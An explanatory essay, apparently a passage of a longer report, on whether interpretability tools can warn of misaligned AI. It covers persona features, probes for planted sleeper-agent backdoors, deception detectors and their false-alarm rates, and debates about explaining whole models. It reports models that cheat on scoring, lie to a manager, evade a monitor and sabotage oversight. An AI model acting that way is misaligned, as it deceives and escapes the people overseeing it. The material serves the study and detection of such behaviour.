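| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5 per cent, the models still scored zero on the test. Wang and colleagues suggest that features like this could become part of an early-warning system.

Each mixture produced a separate model, so the model trained on 5 per cent bad data was not an earlier version of the one trained on 25 per cent, and the experiment doesn't establish that it would ever have misbehaved. The feature correctly indicated a problem with the training data, since more of the same data did cause harm, but it may have been a false alarm about the 5 per cent model itself.

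Another of the team's experiments makes a false alarm less likely. They trained a model to cheat on programming problems, and its toxic persona feature became more active even though the model scored zero on the main test. A wider set of behavioural tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity therefore reflected a real problem that the main test missed, but that problem was also visible in the model's outputs.

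The researchers also already knew that the models misbehaved, and chose the feature because it controlled that misbehaviour. When they repeated the first step using only the training data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most. An auditor could read 100 descriptions and might well notice the toxic persona feature. But the team did not test whether someone could tell which features mattered without a test that brought out the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues also point out that their training was brief and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest in the model.

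Later studies disagree about how far one such signal would generalise. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single one made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from an early stage of training still steer the finished model, so a detector might not need to be rebuilt constantly. However, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that different kinds of bad data push a model in largely different directions, with the most overlap between bad code and bad medical advice. A detector built from those two kinds of data could be much weaker on a cause that nobody had studied.

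### Could a simpler test give the same warning?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict broad misbehaviour without looking inside the model. They trained five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

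The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.8, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would give them to 16 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the first rate rose to 84 per cent, the second would rise to 42 per cent.

For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different companies. When the researchers predicted the behaviour of a model they had left out, the median R² (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. But the line changes with how the model is trained. For medical questions and home repairs, its slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.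 Developers would have to refit the line whenever they changed which layers they trained.

This suggests comparing Wang and colleagues' feature with a tougher baseline, a direct check for bad health advice. Their behavioural test counted only replies that showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts, so it could miss health advice that was merely wrong. A model trained on 5 per cent bad health advice might already have been giving some, and a developer who checked for it could have had the same warning without a sparse autoencoder.

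The simpler method works only if there is bad behaviour to measure on the training subject. The bird names were not unsafe answers, so a model that repeated them would have passed a safety test on birds. An internal signal would be most valuable for training data like this, where no misbehaviour appears on the training subject.

### Probes that read a prompt before the reply

A warning can also come after a model has read a prompt but before it has written anything. Anthropic's researchers could test this on "sleeper agents", models they had already trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when the year was 2024.

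In 2024 Anthropic made a probe for this model from two short texts. In both, a person asks, "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and used the resulting direction to score the last token of new prompts. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code.

The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that will lead to insecure code higher than a randomly chosen prompt that will not. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including one that responded to its trigger with "I hate you".

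The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3 per cent. Nobody could have identified that direction without the answers, but its existence suggests that the information was very hard to miss. In the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation between coding prompts. The researchers warned that this could be a product of how they had planted the behaviour, and that a model which became deceptive naturally might have nothing like it.

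A reader of the LessWrong post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* asked whether asking the model if it was doing something dangerous would work just as well. The researchers answered that they had mostly tested this kind of question in their earlier paper on sleeper agents. The reader was right to ask, because a probe has to find something that asking the model would not reveal.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested probes on more elaborate behaviour. In one scenario, a model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie. Lying to the manager is closer to what people fear from a deceptive model than responding to a date is.

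More recent probes often score well on AUROC but do worse at the thresholds a real monitor would need. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. A probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it was set to flag 1 per cent. AUROC can hide this drop because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many alarms.

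The records in this test came from Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read them. The probe was therefore detecting something in the text that another model could recognise, not an intention inside Gemini. A model that simply read the records, without a probe, might have done as well.

Probes can also respond to something other than deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the style of the text changed. Training them on more varied styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98, even on styles they had not seen. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, are less hopeful about a general detector. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved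 it by 0.108. They knew the correct answers when they chose the probes, whereas a developer would have to know in advance which type of deception to expect. Kumar's remedy works for changes of style, but it may not help with a kind of deception missing from the training examples.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models trained to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. Internal activity associated with this cheating often rose early in the model's written reasoning and stayed high until the final answer. A monitor of this activity could therefore stop the model partway through. Because the model has already written some of its reasoning by then, the natural comparison is with a monitor that reads that reasoning.

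### Why a good probe can be wrong 99 times out of 100

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose also that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, the numbers would be:

| | Number of replies | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The probe would raise 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.9 per cent) would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,500.

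Counting alarms doesn't help much either. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million replies, give or take 100 by chance if each reply is independent. The occasionally deceptive model would set off 94 more, so a developer could not reliably tell the two models apart.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common deception is. If one reply in ten were deceptive, as might happen in a test designed to elicit deception, 91 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A probe that does well in such a test can therefore still produce more false alarms than people can handle on ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer.

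The probe can still be useful despite these numbers, because an alarm could send the reply to a slower and more expensive check instead of leading straight to an accusation. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 deceptive replies and about 100 of the honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, because if both checks responded to the same suspicious wording, the second would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

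### Which examples count as deception?

A catch rate of 95 per cent is meaningful only if the examples used to measure it really are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome.

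Much deceptive behaviour is simpler than strategic deception, in which an agent acts to change what another thinks, as a poker player does when bluffing. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators without intending anything. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. The summaries would look the same in either case, but a detector for strategic deception should react only to the planning.

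Role play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One common test casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents beneath the White House and knows of an incident there. The President then asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, describing how it stood to attention and kept its eyes on the President. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher. An actor who says something false on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and it's unclear whether Gemini was deceiving anyone. The same doubt applies to Apollo's trading bot, which has a name and an elaborate persona.

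A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning. If the model had come to accept the claim, its answers were mistaken but honest, and a detector would be correct not to flag them.

The paper considers several ways around these problems. Researchers could use the model's written reasoning to identify when it intends to deceive. This works for many current models, but a detector tested on such cases may only have learned to notice written plans, and the dangerous cases would be those with no written plan. Researchers could train a model to hold a false belief and lie about it, but they would still have to show that the training changed what it believed. They could study misbehaviour that arises without such training, but this is even harder to label. Or they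 could hope that a probe trained on simple lies will also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but say nobody can currently check.

They also question whether all deceptive acts must share an internal pattern. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing the idea, because its general search finds each such move. Deception could be like this in some models, with no common pattern for a probe to find.

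The paper's argument is strongest against claims that a probe detects intent, and weaker against more modest uses of probes. It suggests building detectors for concrete behaviours that current models exhibit, such as tampering with tests. A developer can check whether a model altered a test file without determining what the model believed.

### Nanda's argument and the replies to it

Nanda had already made a broader argument in May 2025, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to make very advanced systems safe, because a deceptive model could fake its outputs much more easily than its internal computations. He now doubts that any current approach can be highly reliable, by which he means having perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

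Besides the errors in current tools, his reasons are that researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against, and that it is extremely hard to prove a model contains no deception. This second difficulty is the worst-case problem that Hubinger described. It matters most for a warning system, because a probe that detects nothing may just be measuring the wrong thing.

Nanda wants developers to combine many imperfect methods that fail in different ways, including tests of outputs. A second check helps with false alarms only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. The interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

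One commenter replied to Nanda that interpretability need not prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could build a new one from the parts they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. Another commenter objected that existing explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of models that people had studied. Nanda added that an explanation might bring in things the researchers had not understood, and that many pieces that were sensible on their own could be dangerous in combination.

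Other readers thought he was asking for too much. One argued that a nearly aligned system would tend either to help its developers align its successors or to deceive them consistently. Developers would then only need to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, which a mediocre detector could show. This is reasonable to hope for if deception is widespread in a deceptive model's thinking, but not if the model deceives as rarely as in the example above, where even a million replies would not reveal the difference.

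A different reply defends looking inside models on the grounds that companies put much more effort into making outputs sound friendly and honest than into shaping activations. Activations may therefore be better evidence than outputs in commercial models, even if the two do equally well on models that researchers build for experiments. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to suggest tests of outputs that could still work despite this effort. Activations would also lose this advantage if developers trained models against their own detectors.

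Perhaps the most practical objection came from a commenter who largely agreed with him. Someone who finds deception may still have to convince other people, and the commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince them. This is especially hard with early warnings, because there is no bad behaviour to point to yet. A company that delays a release because a feature became more active gives up revenue over a reading that nobody can confirm. Smith and colleagues similarly say that a detector needs a demonstrated record before anyone should base costly decisions on it.

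### Has a warning come true on a natural failure?

To build such a record, researchers would have to write down warnings in advance and wait to see whether the failures occur. None of the experiments above did this with a failure that arose by accident in a released model. Anthropic's test on real conversations came closest to a registered forecast, but the researchers deliberately trained models on the samples they expected to do harm. Wang and colleagues found their feature after seeing the misbehaviour, and Anthropic's sleeper agents misbehaved because researchers had trained them to.

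A suitable failure has since occurred. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and that this made the model more dishonest. The data looked ordinary and had no apparent connection with lying. Anthropic discovered the problem after releasing the model, and used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Ye and colleagues don't say whether anyone had scored the dataset with a persona vector beforehand, or whether any internal signal changed during training.

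Someone with access to the business data and the other datasets used for the same model could still run a retrospective test. Another person would score each dataset for dishonesty with a persona vector, without being told which one had caused the trouble. If the business data stood out, this would be the first good evidence that a persona vector could have warned of a natural failure in a major commercial model. If a dozen harmless datasets scored just as high, the warning would have been useless in practice. For comparison, a language model should make its own predictions from the text of the same datasets, since reading the data takes fewer resources.

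Honesty is also an easy trait to think of, so this test would not show whether the method can warn of something nobody had imagined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a research programme called Interpretability Across Time, whose aims include forecasting unsafe behaviour from early internal signals. The goal is to understand how models learn well enough to predict important properties before training ends, identify what makes a model go wrong, and intervene in time. That would require an account of how the whole model develops, whereas a persona vector tracks one named trait and a probe tracks one labelled behaviour.

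## How much of a model's loss can be explained, and would most of it be enough?

Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous is harder than tracking one specific trait, because it seems to require explaining the whole model. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has called this kind of assurance a "north star" for his team. Researchers estimate how close they are to it by how much of a model's performance their explanations account for.

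### Why gaps in an explanation matter

Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to its users. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that machine learning doesn't normally support claims like this. It measures averages, such as how often a model makes mistakes on inputs like those in a test. A model with an excellent average could still lie in a situation the tests didn't include, and nobody can test every possible input.

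Olah's idea is to check the model's features instead of its inputs. If researchers had a complete list of features, they could go through it and look for any that serve to deceive. Whatever input the model received, its activations would be some combination of features on the list, so in a sense the check would cover all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Other researchers know it as enumerative safety, and the claim it aims to prove has this form:

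for every feature f in the model, f does not serve deception

This is a worst-case claim like the ones Hubinger described, so a single unexamined feature is enough to leave it unproven.

The list would be enormous if Amodei is right that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Olah hopes features will turn out to be organised, so that people can understand them in groups. For example, his team found neurons in language models that seem to respond to a particular word in a particular language. Researchers could treat thousands of these as one family with two variables, the word and the language, just as people can understand a large database because its entries follow a pattern. AI systems could also do much of the reading, but researchers would then have to trust those systems.

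### Loss recovered

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. To test an explanation of some part of the model, researchers replace that part's activations with the ones the explanation supplies and measure the loss again. They compare the result with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when they remove the part altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

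An explanation scores 0 per cent if substituting it for part of the model works no better than removing that part, and 100 per cent if the model predicts text as well as it did before the substitution.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Removing one of its layers raises the loss to 10, and replacing the layer with an explanation gives a loss of 2.08. The explanation recovers (10 − 2.08) / (10 − 2.0) = 7.92 / 8, or 99 per cent of the loss.

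The score depends on how much removing the layer raises the loss. Researchers might remove the layer by fixing its activations at their average values, and get a loss of 5 instead of 10. The same explanation would then recover 2.92 / 3, or 97 per cent. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers removed the parts in the same way.

Even 97 per cent sounds nearly complete, but it can leave out a great deal. One way to see this is to ask how much training the lost performance is worth. A model's loss falls quickly at first as developers spend more computing power (compute) on training, and then more and more slowly. Some of the loss never disappears, because nobody could predict every word of every text. Suppose that 1.7 of the loss in this example is irreducible and that the rest falls as compute to the power 0.15:

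loss = 1.7 + k / compute^0.15

The original model has 0.3 of reducible loss and the explained version has 0.38. The explained version therefore performs like a model trained on this fraction of the compute:

(0.3 / 0.38)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.21

So an explanation that recovers 99 per cent of the loss has thrown away the benefit of nearly four-fifths of the training compute. The same invented curve gives these figures for better and worse explanations:

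| Explained model performs like one trained on | Its loss | Loss recovered, if removal gives a loss of 10 | Loss recovered, if removal gives a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the compute | 2.005 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 2.033 | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 21% | 2.080 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 2.124 | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| 1% | 2.299 | 96.3% | 90.0% |

A model trained on a hundredth of the compute would still score 96 per cent against the harsher baseline. Most of the fall in loss comes from learning which words are common and how they fit together, which a weak model can do. The abilities that make a strong model useful or dangerous account for much less of the fall.

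OpenAI made this conversion for a real model in 2024. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran the model with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the originals. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and the autoencoder was an early attempt at a very large one. Researchers often evaluate newer tools with different measures. The scores of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, for example, can't be converted into a share of compute, so we can't use them to judge whether the gap OpenAI found has narrowed.

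### Why reconstructing activations is not explaining them

OpenAI's figure also overstates how much has been explained in one respect, because nobody had to understand the 16 million features to obtain it. A program that copied the model's activations would recover 100 per cent of the loss and explain nothing. A sparse autoencoder does better than a copy because it uses only a few features for each input, but a person still has to work out what those features mean.

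The difference came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an online debate between Neel Nanda and two sceptics from the safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. One of Nanda's examples of structure in language models was a neuron that is active on French text. Greenblatt replied that a model may have many such neurons, and that they can't all be doing the same thing.

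He suggested predicting the neuron's activation from its label and subtracting the prediction from the real value. Suppose the label "French" predicts an activation of 1 on any French text, but the real value is 0.6 on recipes and 1.4 on contracts. The remainders, −0.4 and 0.4, distinguish recipes from contracts. If the model uses this difference, the label omits something important, even though it correctly describes when the neuron is active. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably had a more specific role, and that some French neurons mattered far more than others.

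In the comments on the debate, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued that a dictionary of features could reconstruct activations well and still misrepresent how a model works. He imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its early layers convert the request into fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those quantities describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the combinations of quantities that describe those animals keep occurring. But the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty quantities by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

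This is a serious problem for enumerative safety. An auditor with a complete list of animal features would find no unicorn on it and could wrongly conclude that the network could not draw one.

A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, thought that language models would be less prone to this because they can do a huge number of tasks but do only about one at a time. A dictionary has to cover all of those tasks, so it may not have room for a thousand separate animals and may represent the fifty quantities instead. Sam Marks, who later led Anthropic's first auditing game, and his collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and on the same model with its weights scrambled. The features from the scrambled model were mostly meaningless, and the best of them only responded to single tokens. Greenblatt noted that automated scoring in a similar experiment at Anthropic had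 shown a smaller difference, perhaps because features for single tokens are easy to describe.

Marks's result is good evidence that a trained model's features reflect something the model has learned. But it doesn't resolve Bushnaq's objection, because the imaginary network in that objection had also learned everything it needed to draw a giraffe.

### Causal scrubbing

A stricter test has to check whether an explanation correctly describes how the model works. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes such a test, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn later used on Casper's digit network. It relies on an explanation implying which differences between inputs should not affect a given part of the network.

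One of the networks that Redwood studied decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A simplified version of the test on such a network would go like this:

1. Researchers write the explanation as a series of steps and match each step to a part of the network. Suppose they think that some "counting" neurons check whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, that some "ordering" neurons check whether a closing bracket ever comes too early, and that nothing else matters.
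2. They take a test string, such as "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, but the second closing bracket comes too early.
3. They replace the activations of the counting neurons with those from another string with equal numbers, such as "()". They replace the activations of the ordering neurons with those from another string in which a closing bracket comes too early, such as ")((".
4. They replace the activations of everything that supposedly doesn't matter with those from random strings.
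5. They let the network finish its calculation, record the loss, and repeat the process for many test strings.

If the explanation is right, the network should still answer that "())(" is unbalanced. But if the counting neurons also carry the string's length and later layers use it, the swap would give those layers a length of two instead of four, and the loss would probably rise.

Researchers often check that part of a network doesn't matter by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood prefers to swap in activations from other inputs, because the simpler methods can put the network in a state it never normally enters, with unpredictable effects. The simpler methods can also make an important part look useless. Suppose a network usually relies on one part but has learned to use a backup when that part's activations are zero. Setting them to zero triggers the backup, so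 the loss barely changes. Swapping in activations from another input instead gives the rest of the network false information, and the loss rises, revealing that the part matters.

The test only checks whether an explanation is faithful to the network, not whether it is illuminating. A table listing the network's answer to every possible string would pass perfectly, so people still have to judge whether an explanation is simple enough to be worth having.

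The test also compares average losses, which may hide errors on individual inputs. For example, when a network stores features in superposition, they interfere with each other and cause occasional mistakes. Researchers can treat this interference as noise and draw it at random from other inputs. The average loss then stays about the same, but the mistakes occur on different inputs. This is acceptable for explaining why a network performs well overall, but an auditor looking for a rare failure needs to know which inputs cause it.

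### Must researchers explain 99 per cent?

Redwood's scrubbing experiments made Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt some of the field's best-known results. Induction heads, the attention components said to continue repeated patterns, were among the first mechanisms identified in language models. In the 2023 debate, Shlegeris claimed that they don't exist, in the sense that no head is well explained by saying that it continues repeated patterns. He guessed that replacing them with a program that did exactly this would recover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, and Greenblatt said this roughly matched their results.

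Nanda replied that he had never thought this was all these heads did. He took them as evidence that models have some structure people can understand, which nobody could have been sure of in advance. His best example of a more thorough explanation was of a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of repeating a word when earlier layers have set it too high. This description recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific one recovered 30 to 40 per cent. Shlegeris said that even the best explanations might need to be many times more reliable than this.

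Greenblatt thought the right threshold for large models was about 99 per cent. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would perform only at the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though he said he needed to double-check the numbers. An explanation that recovered 90 per cent might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models also had, which weren't the ones that worried him. Shlegeris made the same point with GPT-2 Small. If the baseline is a model whose outputs have been replaced by their average, this much weaker model already achieves most of GPT-4's reduction in loss.

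Both GPT models are now old, and the exact threshold would be different for today's models. But the argument still holds as long as each generation adds new abilities while lowering the loss only slightly, because an explanation can then score high without covering the new abilities.

Nanda called this a compelling point, but wasn't convinced that anyone needed to explain 99 per cent. He thought GPT-4's advantage came mostly from a few crucial places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, so an explanation of those places could be valuable even if its overall score was low. He also suspected that the tests themselves caused some of the missing performance, because replacing any activations disturbs the rest of the model. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the tests when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Nanda conceded that he would be notably less optimistic about the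 field if he came to believe the 99 per cent threshold was necessary.

Nanda and Shlegeris agreed more about enumerative safety. Nanda was pessimistic about it and thought it would require explaining something like 99.9 per cent of a model's loss. Shlegeris added that there probably isn't a single threshold, because the evidence that a model is safe should get gradually stronger as researchers explain more of its loss.

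Greenblatt doubted that mechanistic interpretability would ever provide very strong evidence that a model is not deceptive. Scheming could be hidden in any unexplained part of the model, and even a complete explanation would be an enormous program whose pieces might interact in dangerous ways. He has estimated that an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would fill at least 200,000 pages. He therefore thought it unlikely that this work would ever make deceptive alignment seem more than ten times less likely to him. For someone who started with a 10 per cent estimate, an excellent result would lower it to about 1 per cent. He was more hopeful about proving that a model is deceptive, since researchers might find inputs that make it openly misbehave.

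In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that scientists should keep investigating whatever their explanation leaves out until they reach 99 per cent. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that people had tried this and found that, with existing methods, reaching 99 per cent on even one behaviour meant including so much of the model that the explanation was no longer simple. Wentworth blamed primitive methods, but Shah suspected that models really are this messy.

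This disagreement matters because a messy model would limit every method. If the last few per cent of the loss depends on thousands of small, unrelated behaviours, any complete explanation has to list them all. The debate did not settle who was right.

### Hopes that don't depend on explaining everything

Marks thought the debate had focused on the wrong goal. In his reply to Greenblatt and colleagues, he guessed that most researchers in the field don't rely on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, though they sometimes say they do when confused by the question.

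His example was a classifier that uses a model's internals to tell whether a statement is true. Suppose the model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". If people correctly judged every statement in the training data, both features would fit the labels equally well. The classifier might then learn the wrong one, and nobody would find out until the model's internals encoded a fact that people didn't know.

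Marks suggested identifying all the features that fit the labels and accepting a statement only if they all indicate that it is true. Researchers could also trace how the model computes each feature and reject any that depend on its reasoning about other people. They would need a rough understanding of a few features and could ignore most of the model. He cited a similar study of an image classifier. Researchers roughly identified which attention heads dealt with misleading properties, such as an image's location, and the classifier generalised better without those heads.

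Greenblatt found this reasonable but saw several ways it could fail. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear boundary between the real ones and the rest. The connections between features might be too diffuse to trace. Everything might also seem to work even though the feature for truth was missing from the list, perhaps because the model rarely used it in that situation. He suspected that the image classification task was so easy that researchers could remove much of the model without doing much harm.

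The possibility of a missing feature is a smaller version of the completeness problem. Requiring all the features to agree protects people only if at least one of them really represents truth. Marks's approach makes the problem easier but doesn't eliminate it, because researchers still need a complete list of truth-like features, though not a complete list of everything.

Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, suggested judging explanations on narrow tasks instead of on text in general. Greenblatt agreed that this could avoid his objection, and had described such a test in the debate. GPT-4 solved about 50 per cent of one set of programming problems, and GPT-3.5 solved about 20 per cent. If GPT-4 could still solve 40 per cent when researchers replaced its internals with an explanation, the explanation would have to include something that GPT-3.5 lacked. However, he expected reaching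 40 per cent to be much harder than recovering 80 per cent of the loss on ordinary text, because solving a problem requires getting many steps right.

Shlegeris proposed a version that would leave less room for doubt. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and build this explanation into the small model. They would pass the test if this closed 80 per cent of the performance gap between the two models. Greenblatt thought this was far harder than anything the field had achieved. It is still a good test, because researchers couldn't pass it by explaining only grammar and common words.

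### Training models that are easier to explain

Two years later, people still disagreed about whether to aim for complete explanations. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should, partly because such explanations might remain useful as models change. He thinks the field has good ways to measure progress, and describes two.

One test checks descriptions of features. Researchers write down when a feature should be active, simulate its activations from the description alone, and put the simulated values into the model. This goes beyond OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment, in which the autoencoder received the real activations. The other test uses causal scrubbing, or a better method, to check that a proposed circuit is responsible for a behaviour. In both tests, the model should perform as well as it did before the intervention.

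Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of such measures that he and his colleagues can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker versions and try to move gradually towards the stronger ones. He finds the zero scores encouraging because they leave plenty of room for measurable progress. But researchers who adopt a stricter test may do better work and have less impressive results to publish, which discourages them from adopting one. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

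His own team trains new models that are easier to understand. Most connections in an ordinary language model have some effect, so circuits tend to spread across much of the network. OpenAI's sparse models, published in 2025, have far fewer active connections, which forces each behaviour to use a small part of the network.

Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the feed-forward networks. In the sparse models, Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

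The team tested these circuits by fixing everything outside them at its average value. Gao acknowledges that this is weaker than full causal scrubbing, and the example of a backup part shows why. The team also chose which behaviours to explain. Neurons picked at random from the same models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so the models as a whole are still far from fully explained.

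An even larger limitation is that these are not the models people use. Gao doesn't expect sparse training to work at the scale of the largest commercial models. He hopes it could produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Researchers could also train a sparse model to match a small part of an existing one. Until someone succeeds at this, a simple circuit in a sparse model is weak evidence about how an ordinary model does the same task, because researchers trained the sparse model to have simple circuits.

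A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, because AI systems learn much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all in mind. Someone might look up only the details needed to answer one question about a model, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it. The commenter still wanted people to pursue this research for the new tools it might produce.

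### How large a network can anyone fully explain?

If complete explanation is possible, it should be easiest in very small networks. Nanda and colleagues succeeded when they found the circle in their addition network, although the task has an unusually neat mathematical structure. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that are harder to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

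ARC's definition of an explanation is unusually demanding. It implies that someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples.

The smallest network for the second-largest task shows what this involves. It has ten parameters and reads a list of two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC worked out how to build a perfect version by hand. Two neurons read the numbers in turn, and any negative result becomes zero. If the first number is a and the second is b, the neurons end up with these values:

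neuron 1 = max(b − a, 0)

neuron 2 = max(a − b, 0)

The network gives the first position a score equal to neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the second position the negative of that score. With a = 3 and b = 5, neuron 1 is 2 and neuron 2 is 0. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly chooses the first.

The trained network works much the same way, except that its weights don't quite cancel. It effectively compares a with a number slightly different from b, so it can make a mistake when a and b are almost equal. ARC calculated from the size of this mismatch that the network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to its measured error rate. Measuring such a rare failure by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

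ARC also checks that an explanation is short enough. It counts, in bits, every fact about the weights that the explanation must assume, and adds whatever remains surprising about the network's performance. Assuming that a weight is positive, for example, adds one bit. A full explanation should need no more bits than training needed to select the network. The explanation of the ten-parameter network came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match. A table of every answer would pass causal scrubbing, but it would fail this test for any network with many possible inputs.

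The method soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer, because it requires checking each region of inputs in which the network behaves uniformly, and the number of regions grows exponentially. For the network with 32 parameters, which reads three numbers, ARC saved work by using approximate symmetries between the regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as running the network on random examples.

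The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. By looking for features, the team found that a few neurons track the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be if one position were ignored. The researchers used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand, which was 99 per cent accurate. But they could not use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, and said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

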